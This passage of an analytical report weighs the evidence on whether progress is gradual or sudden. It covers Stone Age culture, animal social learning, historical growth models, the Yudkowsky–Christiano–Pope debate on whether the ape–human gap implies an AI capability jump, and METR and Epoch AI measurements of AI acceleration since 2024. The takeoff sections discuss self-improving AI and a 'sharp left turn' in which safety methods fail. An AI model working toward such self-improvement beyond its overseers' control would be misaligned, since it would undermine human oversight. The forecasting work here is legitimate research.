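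Later finds have mostly strengthened their case. In 2002 Christopher Henshilwood and colleagues reported pieces of ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa, engraved with geometric patterns about 77,000 years ago. In 2018 Brooks and colleagues described sites at Olorgesailie, Kenya, from around 300,000 years ago, where people used red pigment and brought stone from at least 25 kilometres away. Paige also counted how many of 21 kinds of stone technology were present at each of 1,195 sites. The highest total, 17, comes from Twin Rivers in Zambia, about 200,000 years ago. But a layer of soil can mix artefacts from many generations, so perhaps no single group there used all 17.

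His step counts show no leap for modern humans either. Before the end of the last ice age, their toolmaking sequences had 7 to 15 steps, with a median of 10. Sequences from Neanderthals and the closely related *Homo heidelbergensis* had 9 to 13, with a median of 10.5. The comparison covers only 17 sequences and excludes art and language, where a revolution might have been more visible.

Gaps in the record can make gradual change look sudden. Of Paige's 1,195 sites, only 58 are older than about 770,000 years. If a practice left traces at one site in a hundred throughout the period, the chance of finding it in at least one of the 58 older sites would be about 44%, while finding it in at least one of the 1,137 younger sites would be almost certain. Several rare practices would seem to begin soon after sites became common, even if people had followed all of them for a million years.

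Stone tools, like symbols, are probably older than the earliest surviving examples. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* extrapolates from the spacing of known finds and estimates that hominins began to flake stone about 3.89 million years ago, almost 600,000 years before the oldest known tools. For wood, the gap between first use and the oldest finds could be far longer. The earliest known wooden spears were preserved in waterlogged ground in northern Europe, and according to Paige, early African sites probably lack such conditions. It would also be a mistake to treat a gap in the stone tool record as a loss of knowledge. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no interval between early African sites long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make stone tools.

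Defenders of a revolution can answer that the early African finds are scattered, and that some practices appeared and later vanished. If people had the capacity all along, the late spread of the new practices needs another explanation. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas proposed that the cause was population density. In their simulations, skills accumulate when enough people are in contact to learn from one another, and decay when there are too few. Practices could therefore appear and disappear for 200,000 years without any change in the brain.

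### Cumulative culture in other animals

Human technology may have diverged from that of other species because only humans can learn from others what they could not have invented alone. Two experiments published in March 2024 tested whether other animals can also do this.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box that holds sugar solution under a clear lid (*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, 2024). To reach the solution, a bee has to push a blue tab out of the way, then push a red tab that turns the lid. Pushing the blue tab alone gives no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and the third for 24, and no bee opened one.

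The researchers then trained some bees as demonstrators, which took about two days per bee. The bees refused to touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Each of 15 untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for up to 13 hours. Five learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for the first step.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees a box that dispensed peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold open a spring-loaded drawer, put the ball in and let the drawer close. In three months none succeeded. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned the skill.

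These results weaken the claim that only humans can learn skills they couldn't invent themselves. They don't show that bees or chimpanzees can build up such skills, because in both cases people supplied the invention and taught the first animal. The failures also depend on the time allowed, since 24 days without success doesn't prove that no bee would ever open the box. Not every skill spreads this easily. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that chimpanzees failed to learn stone flaking from demonstrations, though they may have lacked motivation.

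Whether cumulative culture separates humans from other animals depends on the definition. If cumulative culture only requires improvements that pass from one individual to another, even pigeons may have it. Bridges and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pairs of pigeons flew home repeatedly while the researchers replaced one member at a time. These pairs found better routes more quickly than fixed pairs or lone birds. A stricter definition requires a result that no individual could reach alone, and the experiment doesn't meet it because a single pigeon could in principle have found the same route.

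Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither cumulative change nor accurate copying is unique to humans. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. Morgan and Feldman propose that human culture is special because it is open-ended. Animal traditions can improve for a while but run into limits, whereas people can keep combining steps and ideas into new ones.

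A small difference in learning ability could determine whether a culture keeps accumulating skills. Suppose that each generation invents 5% as many new skills as it inherited and forgets 6% of the inherited ones. The stock of skills shrinks by 1% a generation until only those that individuals can easily reinvent remain. If forgetting falls to 4%, the stock instead grows by 1% a generation and is about 20,000 times as large after a thousand generations. A slight, and possibly very gradual, improvement in learning can therefore reverse the trend in the number of skills.

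### Hanson's growth modes

For the last 12,000 years, economists can study population and world output as well as tools. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argues that world output over two million years went through three growth modes, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. A growth mode is a long period in which output grows at a roughly constant percentage rate. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives Hanson's doubling times:

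| Mode | Doubling time | Compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times as fast |

The world economy has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years, the doubling time at the full industrial rate in Hanson's model. Its latest doubling lasted from 2000 to 2019. In the model, today's economy is still a mixture of farming and industry and has not reached that rate.

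Even in this model, the transitions are gradual. If output were simply the sum of what each mode produced, industry's share would take about 40 years to rise from 10% to 90% in the shift from farming, and farming's share would take about 5,800 years to do the same in the shift from hunting. Hanson prefers a formula in which farming replaced hunting, but industry and farming depended on each other. This makes the Industrial Revolution smoother. On a graph that covers two million years, any of these transitions would still look like a kink.

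Hanson suggests that a fourth mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. This forecast extrapolates from only two earlier transitions and has varied with how he fitted them. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message, he put the current doubling time at 15 years and the next mode's at between one month and four years.

### One law for all of history

The alternative is that growth followed a single rule throughout. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumed that every person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, so technology improves faster when there are more people. He also assumed that, until recently, better technology led to more people and not to richer ones. Together these assumptions imply hyperbolic growth, with a percentage growth rate proportional to the size of the population:

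dy/dt = ay²

Here y is population, t is time and a is a constant. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of ay.

The doubling times follow from 1/y. By the chain rule, 1/y changes at a rate of −(1/y²) × dy/dt = −a, so it falls by a every year. For the population to double from y to 2y, 1/y has to fall by half its value, 1/(2y), which takes 1/(2ay) years. The next doubling, from 2y to 4y, takes half as long, 1/(4ay) years. All the doublings after the first take as long together as the first did, so y reaches infinity 1/(ay) years after the start. Growth keeps speeding up although the rule and the constant never change.

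Kremer also compared several regions that rising seas separated around the end of the last ice age, a test that does not depend on the shape of any long series. By about 1500, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, the same order as their size. That fits the idea that more people produce more inventions. But four or five regions are a very small sample, and they differed in much besides population.

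Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, generalises the law to

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

where y is now world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. When B is 0, growth is exponential. When B is 1, the law is Kremer's. For any B above 0, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last, and output still reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman also added random shocks, so that a plague, for example, could have delayed later inventions by centuries.

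Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling should take about 68% as long as the one before. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047, and under the model the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman does not take the prediction literally, but sees it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could speed up greatly or collapse. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made a similar calculation, in which world population became infinite on 13 November 2026.

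### Why the data cannot easily decide

Hanson's steps and the smooth law give a similar broad outline of history. In Hanson's account, each mode multiplied output by a few hundred, and the next grew about a hundred times as fast. Under the smooth law with B at 0.8, a 300-fold increase in output raises the growth rate about 96-fold. The two accounts differ mainly within a mode. For example, Hanson's farming economy doubles at regular intervals, while under the smooth law each doubling takes less time than the last.

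Suppose a farming population grew eightfold in 2,700 years. Halfway through, it would have been 2.8 times its original size if it doubled every 900 years, or 2.1 times if it followed the smooth law with Roodman's B. A historian would need to know the halfway figure to within about 15% to tell the two apart. Published estimates of world population in AD 1 run from about 170 million to 400 million. Figures for more dates would help only if someone had estimated each one independently, and many old figures were interpolated using an assumed pattern of growth.

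Output estimates for the distant past don't provide a check independent of population. As Hanson explains, the economist Brad De Long built his million-year output series by joining standard output figures to older population estimates. Hanson used a modified version of that series, so his early growth modes also rest largely on population.

Graphs can also hide the steps. When Roodman plots output against the number of years left until 2050, with both axes logarithmic, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like what he calls "gentle undulations" around a straight line. But the 5,000 years from 10,000 to 5000 BC take up less space on the time axis than the 50 years from 1950 to 2000, so a departure from the line that looks small can have lasted for thousands of years. A hyperbola similarly made most of the jumps in warship size disappear.

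In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel criticizes the early population data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued a much older acceleration. He thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well.

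In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that part of the argument rules out only a B of 1, where the growth rate is strictly proportional to size. Any B above 0 still gives accelerating growth and a date at which it becomes infinite. This is correct, but it doesn't make the early figures more reliable, and his own estimate of B depends on them. *A note on historical economic growth*, another response to Garfinkel, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth.

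Modern data are much better, and some economists find steps in them. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. He argues that it rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In this report's terms, those are three kinks with straight lines between them. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that an additive model also forecasts productivity better than an exponential one. If they are right, the percentage growth rate of productivity falls between the kinks, the opposite of what the smooth law implies.

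### The slowdown since 1960

The smooth law fits recent decades poorly. Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) plots the doubling time of the world economy and finds that for most of history it fell along a line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but departed from that line around 1960. World population growth has also slowed, from about 2% a year in the 1960s to about 1% now, so population is not approaching the infinite size that von Foerster projected.

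A possible cause is that Kremer's feedback loop weakened. More people had produced more ideas, and more ideas had fed more people, but families in rich countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Output could still accelerate if larger and richer economies did more research, but so far it has fallen behind the curve. On a curve with Roodman's B that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have doubled in the 13 years before 2019, but the actual doubling took 19 years.

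Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. In standard economic models, growth stays constant only if the modeller assumes that some input, such as population, grows at a constant rate. But population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising at much the same pace. He therefore thinks the last two centuries could be a temporary departure from accelerating growth, or the start of a lasting slowdown.

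The slowdown could be temporary, but most of the support for the law comes from centuries for which the figures are partly guesses, and the law fits worst in the decades with the best data. There is strong evidence that growth has sped up greatly since farming began, but only weak evidence that one unchanging law produced the speedup or that there were exactly three modes.

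## Does the gap between apes and humans mean AI could jump?

Whatever curve human technology followed, chimpanzees did not follow it. Their most elaborate known tools take about half a dozen steps to make, while people build nuclear reactors. Some writers on AI infer from this contrast that machines could leap ahead too. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly in size and design.
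2. Human and chimpanzee achievements differ enormously.
3. A small change in a mind can therefore cause an enormous change in what it can do.
4. A small change to an AI system could do the same.

The claims about brains and achievements are empirical, although both depend on what one measures. The causal claim is also empirical but harder to test, because other things changed along with the brain. The last step is an analogy, and facts about apes cannot establish it without facts about AI.

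Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the argument. His first main opponent was Hanson, the economist who studies growth modes. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano then took over the gradualist side with his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds".

### Steady returns or a threshold?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses human evolution to argue mainly that intelligence did not become steadily harder to improve. By his dates, natural selection took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. He admits that these two steps may not represent equal progress, so he also points to brain sizes, tools and traces of language, which he thinks advanced at a constant or slightly increasing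 rate.

He also cites as evidence the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, because our ancestors could have done the same thinking with less tissue. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have continued to be useful.

This version of the argument doesn't require a jump in human evolution and fits well with the gradual growth of hominin brains, because the sudden change comes later, with AI. People could not use their gains in intelligence to redesign their own brains, but an AI system might redesign itself, so Yudkowsky expects each gain in its intelligence to help it make further gains.

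Yudkowsky argues for a threshold more clearly in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Human brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet they were good enough for nuclear engineering. Since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he infers that a small addition to a mind can make it capable in many fields at once.

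He uses a nuclear reactor to make a similar point about self-improvement. Each neutron in the reactor produces *k* new ones on average. Starting from a million neutrons, a *k* of 0.999 leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, while a *k* of 1.001 gives about 22 billion. The example shows how much can depend on a tiny difference, but it doesn't contain a jump. If *k* rises slowly, the growth rate rises smoothly from −0.1% to +0.1% per generation, and the number of neutrons falls, levels off and then climbs, which would look like a jump only to someone who checked early and then much later.

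### What natural selection was selecting for

Christiano replies that natural selection did not favour technological ability as such. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on designing tools, doing science or building up culture. Simple changes that would greatly improve those abilities could therefore have gone unused for millions of years, until circumstances made them valuable. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called this the changing selection pressures argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

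AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. If a simple change would make a model far more useful, someone has probably already made it, so large, easy gains should not accumulate. Christiano also expects developers to make systems general as soon as they can, even if that makes them slower or more expensive. The first broadly capable AI systems would then be weaker than people and would keep improving from there.

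AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* illustrates this incentive with an invented example. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Suppose that guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and that a gun becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets pass 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. If it did cost that much, bullet speed would jump, but buyers would get little more for their money. Nuclear weapons similarly jumped in explosive power per unit of weight, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. Christiano's reply therefore better supports a prediction of smooth progress in value for money than one of smooth progress on every technical measure.

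He also argues that the gap between apes and humans can shift our beliefs only so far. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the gap, that his account of selection is right. If it is right, we should expect a large gap whether or not intelligence is prone to jumps. It follows that

new odds of jumps ≤ old odds of jumps ÷ *p*

Someone who starts with a 20% belief that intelligence is prone to jumps should end up at no more than 33% if they set *p* at one half, and no more than 71% if they set it at one tenth. The limit therefore depends heavily on how plausible the account was to begin with. Yudkowsky is suspicious of it because theories that explain away the few awkward cases often deserve a low prior probability.

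### Could there be a half-general mind?

Yudkowsky mainly answers that Christiano has shown only that AI might develop differently, not that it will develop smoothly. Developers can't sell an intermediate design if none exists. He thinks no creature on the path to humans had 95% of human generality and a tenth of human impact. He attributes this to how minds work, regardless of what selection happened to favour.

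A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that simple changes could clearly make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. If so, the remaining disagreement is about whether AI developers would find similar changes early. Developers have a reason to look for them because they want useful systems, but they may still not know where to look.

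Yudkowsky also lists inventions whose closest precursors achieved little. He says that no company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas reached a tenth of Amazon's market value, and that no cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. These cases show that this can happen, but he chose them because they are striking, so they are weak evidence of how often it does.

He also concedes that systems such as GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing program, already handled a wide range of tasks without a chimpanzee's depth of understanding, so AI may approach generality more smoothly than evolution did. He finds it very plausible that the first general AI will be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain, but doubts that this would provide much extra time once its developers gave it a hundred times as much computing power.

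Yudkowsky made a more damaging concession in the 2013 paper. He thought it almost certain that selection on hominin brains had intensified, because hominins increasingly competed by outthinking one another. A large gap in ability could then come from a great deal of selection with ordinary returns, so he declined to conclude firmly that improvements had become easier as brains became more sophisticated. This is close to Christiano's position five years later, and it weakens the inference that a large gap in ability must have had a small cause.

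The change may not have been small. By a formula in the same paper, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. With 25-year generations, the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees leave room for about 320 such changes one after another, and for more in parallel. Genome comparisons don't establish how many there were. *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025) reports that the two genomes are about 98.6% identical where they align, which leaves 44 million base pairs that differ. Most of those differences are neutral, so neither figure measures how much the design of the brain changed. Better evidence on when selection acted on genes that affect the brain could test Christiano's account directly.

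### Culture as a one-off gain

The decisive change in the human leap may have been in culture rather than the brain, as Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when AI suddenly becomes much more general and existing safety methods fail.

Quintin Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation that makes about 1.2 billion updates, while the genome gets one round of selection. He argues that in most species nearly all that learning is lost when the animal dies. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of theirs, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. The figure is only illustrative, since it depends on the assumption that one brain update is worth at least one step of genetic change. But it shows how brains could improve smoothly for millions of years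 and then suddenly start to matter much more.

Pope argues that AI training contains no comparable waste. Developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model, rather than training millions of tiny models, discarding everything these have learned and keeping only a slightly better design. They do start each new model from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last. If each model used three times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only half as much as the newest. Recovering all of that effort would add 50% to the computing power behind the newest model, far less than a factor of 100,000.

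A related argument, which Pope's case doesn't depend on, is that language models learn from human text, so they begin with access to much of the knowledge people have accumulated and can't gain that access a second time. They could still become much better at using that knowledge or adding to it.

Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had considered whether culture was a one-off gain. He accepted that humans owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to their numbers and to language, so the Moon landing is an inflated measure of what a single brain can do. But he saw no reason to think there would be no more such gains. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas copies of an AI system might transfer them whole, so humans could be "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". He also gave the counterargument that going from no accumulation to a little may matter more than every later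 improvement.

Pope argues that evolution is no evidence at all about the pace of AI once we understand what caused the human leap and see that AI lacks that cause. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this conclusion is too broad, because the same standard would rule out most arguments from historical comparison. That seems right, though the comparison with evolution is much weaker evidence once the mechanism is known to differ. Evolution is still an example of a long process that left an enormous gain unused until something released it.

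A commenter on Pope's essay asks why farming societies later pulled so far ahead of other human groups, when all of them already had culture. One possible answer, from Kremer's model, is that more people produce more inventions. But that would still be a reason to worry about AI, because developers can copy an AI that does research far faster than a human population can grow.

Pope's picture of other animals is also too simple, since chimpanzees and bumblebees learn skills from one another too. If humans differ mainly in gaining skills faster than they forget them, a slight improvement in learning could have been enough to create the gap. That would support the claim that small changes in a mind can have enormous effects, but the effects would build up over many generations and look like a change in the rate of progress rather than a jump.

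Pope rejects the analogy but doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks AI systems could speed up AI research, with "a sharp upwards kink" around the time they start to contribute more than people do, or could gather new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the start of human culture and easier to study beforehand in existing systems.

### AI Impacts' verdict

AI Impacts published *Will AI see sudden progress?* in February 2018, a day before Christiano's essay. In it, Grace explains that much of the evidence seemed to exist only in private conversations, and that she hoped a written summary would help sort it out. The researchers found no argument that convinced them that AI is more likely than other technologies to produce a large discontinuity, but they consider the question open.

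AI Impacts makes two objections to the comparison with apes. The first is that evolution was not selecting for the things humans excel at. It selected for short-term physical and social success, and humans may not be so far ahead of earlier hominins at that. The second is that human success may owe more to groups that share knowledge than to clever individuals. If the first objection is right, AI Impacts reasons, someone who had aimed for human-like abilities could have produced a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain and somewhat worse versions of those abilities.

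A related argument is that if larger brains set humans apart from apes, more computing hardware could produce a similar jump in AI. The researchers answer that if adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve performance, developers would already be using a great deal of it. A jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly.

They say they might change their minds if individual humans proved radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, if individual ability explained human success better than shared innovation did, or if brain size were closely tied to important skills. The tests of children and apes, and the weak link between brain volume and test scores, mostly support their doubts. Neither result is decisive, because the children were toddlers, and small differences in brain size among people are a poor guide to the effects of a threefold difference between species.

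The page's low estimate for technology in general is more out of date. It rests on about five verified discontinuities of more than ten years of progress, a small fraction of what the full investigation later found. AI Impacts last updated it in May 2020. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Pope do not appear to have revised their arguments about apes and humans in 2025 or 2026 either.

### Possible, but how likely and when?

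Human evolution shows that natural selection could produce minds as general as ours from ape-like ancestors without building a new kind of brain. A modest change to an AI system could therefore have very large effects. None of the objections above rules this out, because they concern whether such a change is likely to catch AI developers unprepared.

The gap between apes and humans can't tell us how likely AI is to jump. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that humans and chimpanzees are a single case, and raises others, such as chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards, yet leopards prey on them. Intelligence evidently doesn't bring dominance at every level, but this is equally consistent with a threshold in individual ability and a threshold in culture.

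The single case of human evolution is also subject to a selection effect, because only an intelligent species could ask the question. Yudkowsky notes that even if intelligence were extremely unlikely to evolve, any intelligent species would still find that it had evolved on its own planet. He argues that the time between *Australopithecus* and modern humans was too short to have included a step that hard. Even if he is right, a step that was easy for evolution could still have been gradual.

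The comparison also doesn't give a date or a duration. In the 2021 comments, Yudkowsky treats the 10,000 years in which people went from mediocre improvement of their own thinking to building AI as an eyeblink, equivalent to perhaps a month of AI development. Scaling the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees down to 70 years of AI research gives a similar figure, with 10,000 years becoming about five weeks. But 10,000 years is also about 400 human generations, each of which had time to learn, invent and teach. Whether the human leap looks sudden or slow depends on whether one scales it to AI by evolutionary time or by generations, and the history of apes and humans gives no reason to prefer either.

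## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The measured history of AI systems is more direct evidence about their pace of progress than any comparison with apes. There is a fairly strong case that scores began to rise faster around 2024 in two widely used series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. It is less clear whether the change was a jump, a kink or a smooth acceleration, whether it extends beyond mathematics and programming, and how much of it comes from changes in the tests.

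### How the two measures work

The ECI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks using item response theory. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because very low or very high scores measure ability poorly.

METR starts from human working time. In the procedure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates a time where it has no reliable one. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

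success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The coefficient β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people.

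This has the same form as the ECI formula, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on how long humans take to do each task, while Epoch AI estimates it from the AI scores. Epoch AI also gives each benchmark its own slope, whereas METR uses one slope per model for all tasks.

METR's current suite has 228 tasks from three sources. Of these, 66 are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of longer software tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems.

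### A breakpoint in April 2024

Epoch AI first looked for a break among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set or shared a new record. It fitted two connected straight lines, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put the breakpoint on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 ECI points per year before that date and by 15.5 per year afterwards, about 1.85 times as fast.

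The kinked line fit the data better than a single straight line, even after a penalty for its extra coefficients. The Bayes factor, which measures how far the data should shift the odds between two models, was 5.7, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would end up about 85% confident in the kink. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the kinked line had the better Bayesian information criterion (BIC) about 80% of the time.

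The size and date of the change are much less certain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

Progress before the breakpoint was slower on average, but uneven. According to Epoch AI's estimates, the record rose from 104.0 in December 2021 to 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. That is about 17 points a year, as fast as any pace since. Over the next 13 months it rose by only 1.5 points. The average of 8.3 combines this rapid rise with the near standstill that followed, and some of the later acceleration may be a recovery from the standstill. The early scores are too uncertain to establish this. The interval for Gopher, the DeepMind model that begins the series, runs from 82 to 110.

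METR's time horizons form a longer series, going back to GPT-2 in 2019. They doubled roughly every seven months up to GPT-4 and have doubled faster since 2024. This series also has a lull after GPT-4. On the current task suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and a version of it released eight months later had a horizon of 3.6 minutes.

### METR's doubling times

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the growth of time horizons. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the full series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year at the full-series rate and about 17-fold at the rate since 2024.

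| Series | Periods compared | Increase in pace |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | before and after April 2024 | 85% |
| Time horizon, older suite, Epoch AI's fit | before and after October 2024 | 40% |
| Time horizon, older suite, METR's fit | full series and since 2024 | 80% |
| Time horizon, newer suite, METR's fit | full series and since 2024 | 120% |

METR compares the trend since 2024 with the trend across the full series, so its comparisons are not true slope ratios. The full series includes the recent models, which makes the contrast smaller than it would be in a comparison of before and after. But the recent trend starts during the lull, which makes the contrast larger.

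The last two rows also show how much the choice of tasks matters. The models had not changed, but on the new suite the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

The lengths of the long tasks are another weak point. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the method, acknowledges that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, a doubling every 113 days. If overestimated task lengths had inflated only the second figure, by a factor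 of two, the true doubling time would have been 193 days, almost exactly the long-run pace. An error that large in one figure alone may be unlikely, but the example shows how sensitive a doubling time measured over nine months is to such errors.

METR also found a mistake in its fitting method. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that a penalty in the calculation made every success curve too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made progress look faster than it was. The correction in March 2026 reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This leaves the acceleration almost intact, because a 20% fall is only about a third of a doubling and the horizon had doubled more than seven times since early 2024. If only the end of the trend moved, the doubling time since 2024 would lengthen from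 89 days to about 93.

### Eight curves and four metrics

Comparing a straight line with a kinked one leaves out smooth acceleration, as Epoch AI acknowledged in its first analysis. In April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader study with four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a test on unusual machine-learning problems.

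Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric: a straight line, a line with at most one breakpoint, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and five curves that accelerate smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long stretch of text before they answer.

The choice of data points can also affect the result, so the researchers prepared four versions of each series: the models that set records, the main numbered releases from three leading developers, the best score available on each day, and a daily series that rises evenly from one record to the next. For each version, they judged each curve mainly by how well it predicted the next six months of data. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

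Three of the metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration relative to a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

Individual models in Epoch AI's earlier data illustrate the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, and two days later o3, which is. GPT-4.1 scored 137.4 on the ECI and o3 scored 146.8, and their uncertainty intervals don't overlap. GPT-4.1 scored 11.6 points higher than GPT-4, which came out 25 months earlier, a gain of about 5.5 points a year. The best reasoning models gained about 16 points a year from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to Google's Gemini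 3 Pro in November 2025.

### Jump, kink or smooth acceleration?

The best-fitting description has separate trends for two kinds of model, rather than one trend that changed on a certain date. The second kind started at a higher level and improved faster, so the frontier shows both a jump and a kink where it passes from one kind to the other, much as the Atlantic speed record passed from ships to aeroplanes. A single line fitted to the whole record mixes these two effects.

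Epoch AI's first analysis required its two lines to meet, so it couldn't represent a jump. That may explain why the estimated breakpoint came before the first public reasoning model. Suppose the frontier jumped by 3 points when o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on the same day. The new line, extended backwards, would meet the old one about five months earlier, in April. An estimated breakpoint in April is therefore compatible with a change that began in September.

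Smooth acceleration is also hard to rule out. On each individual metric, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to a precise growth rate. A parabola can stay within about 1.5 points of the kinked ECI line over all four years, while the 17 records typically lie almost 3 points from that line, so there is too little data to easily tell a gradual bend from a sharp one. Ho and colleagues caution that their detection method assumes a single breakpoint, whereas real accelerations may be more continuous.

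Reasoning models aren't clearly distinct from other models either. Within a few months, developers also began using more computing power when models answer questions and relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Because these changes arrived together, Epoch AI can't separate their effects.

They may also have helped more in some fields than in others. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that has to pass tests. Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating metrics are concentrated in mathematics and programming, which developers had targeted. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check, such as legal advice or management.

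### Could the tests explain the change?

Lewis, who argues that AI capability has no good scale, also doubts that the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other. He thinks both may have switched at about the same time to tests that exaggerate the progress of reasoning models.

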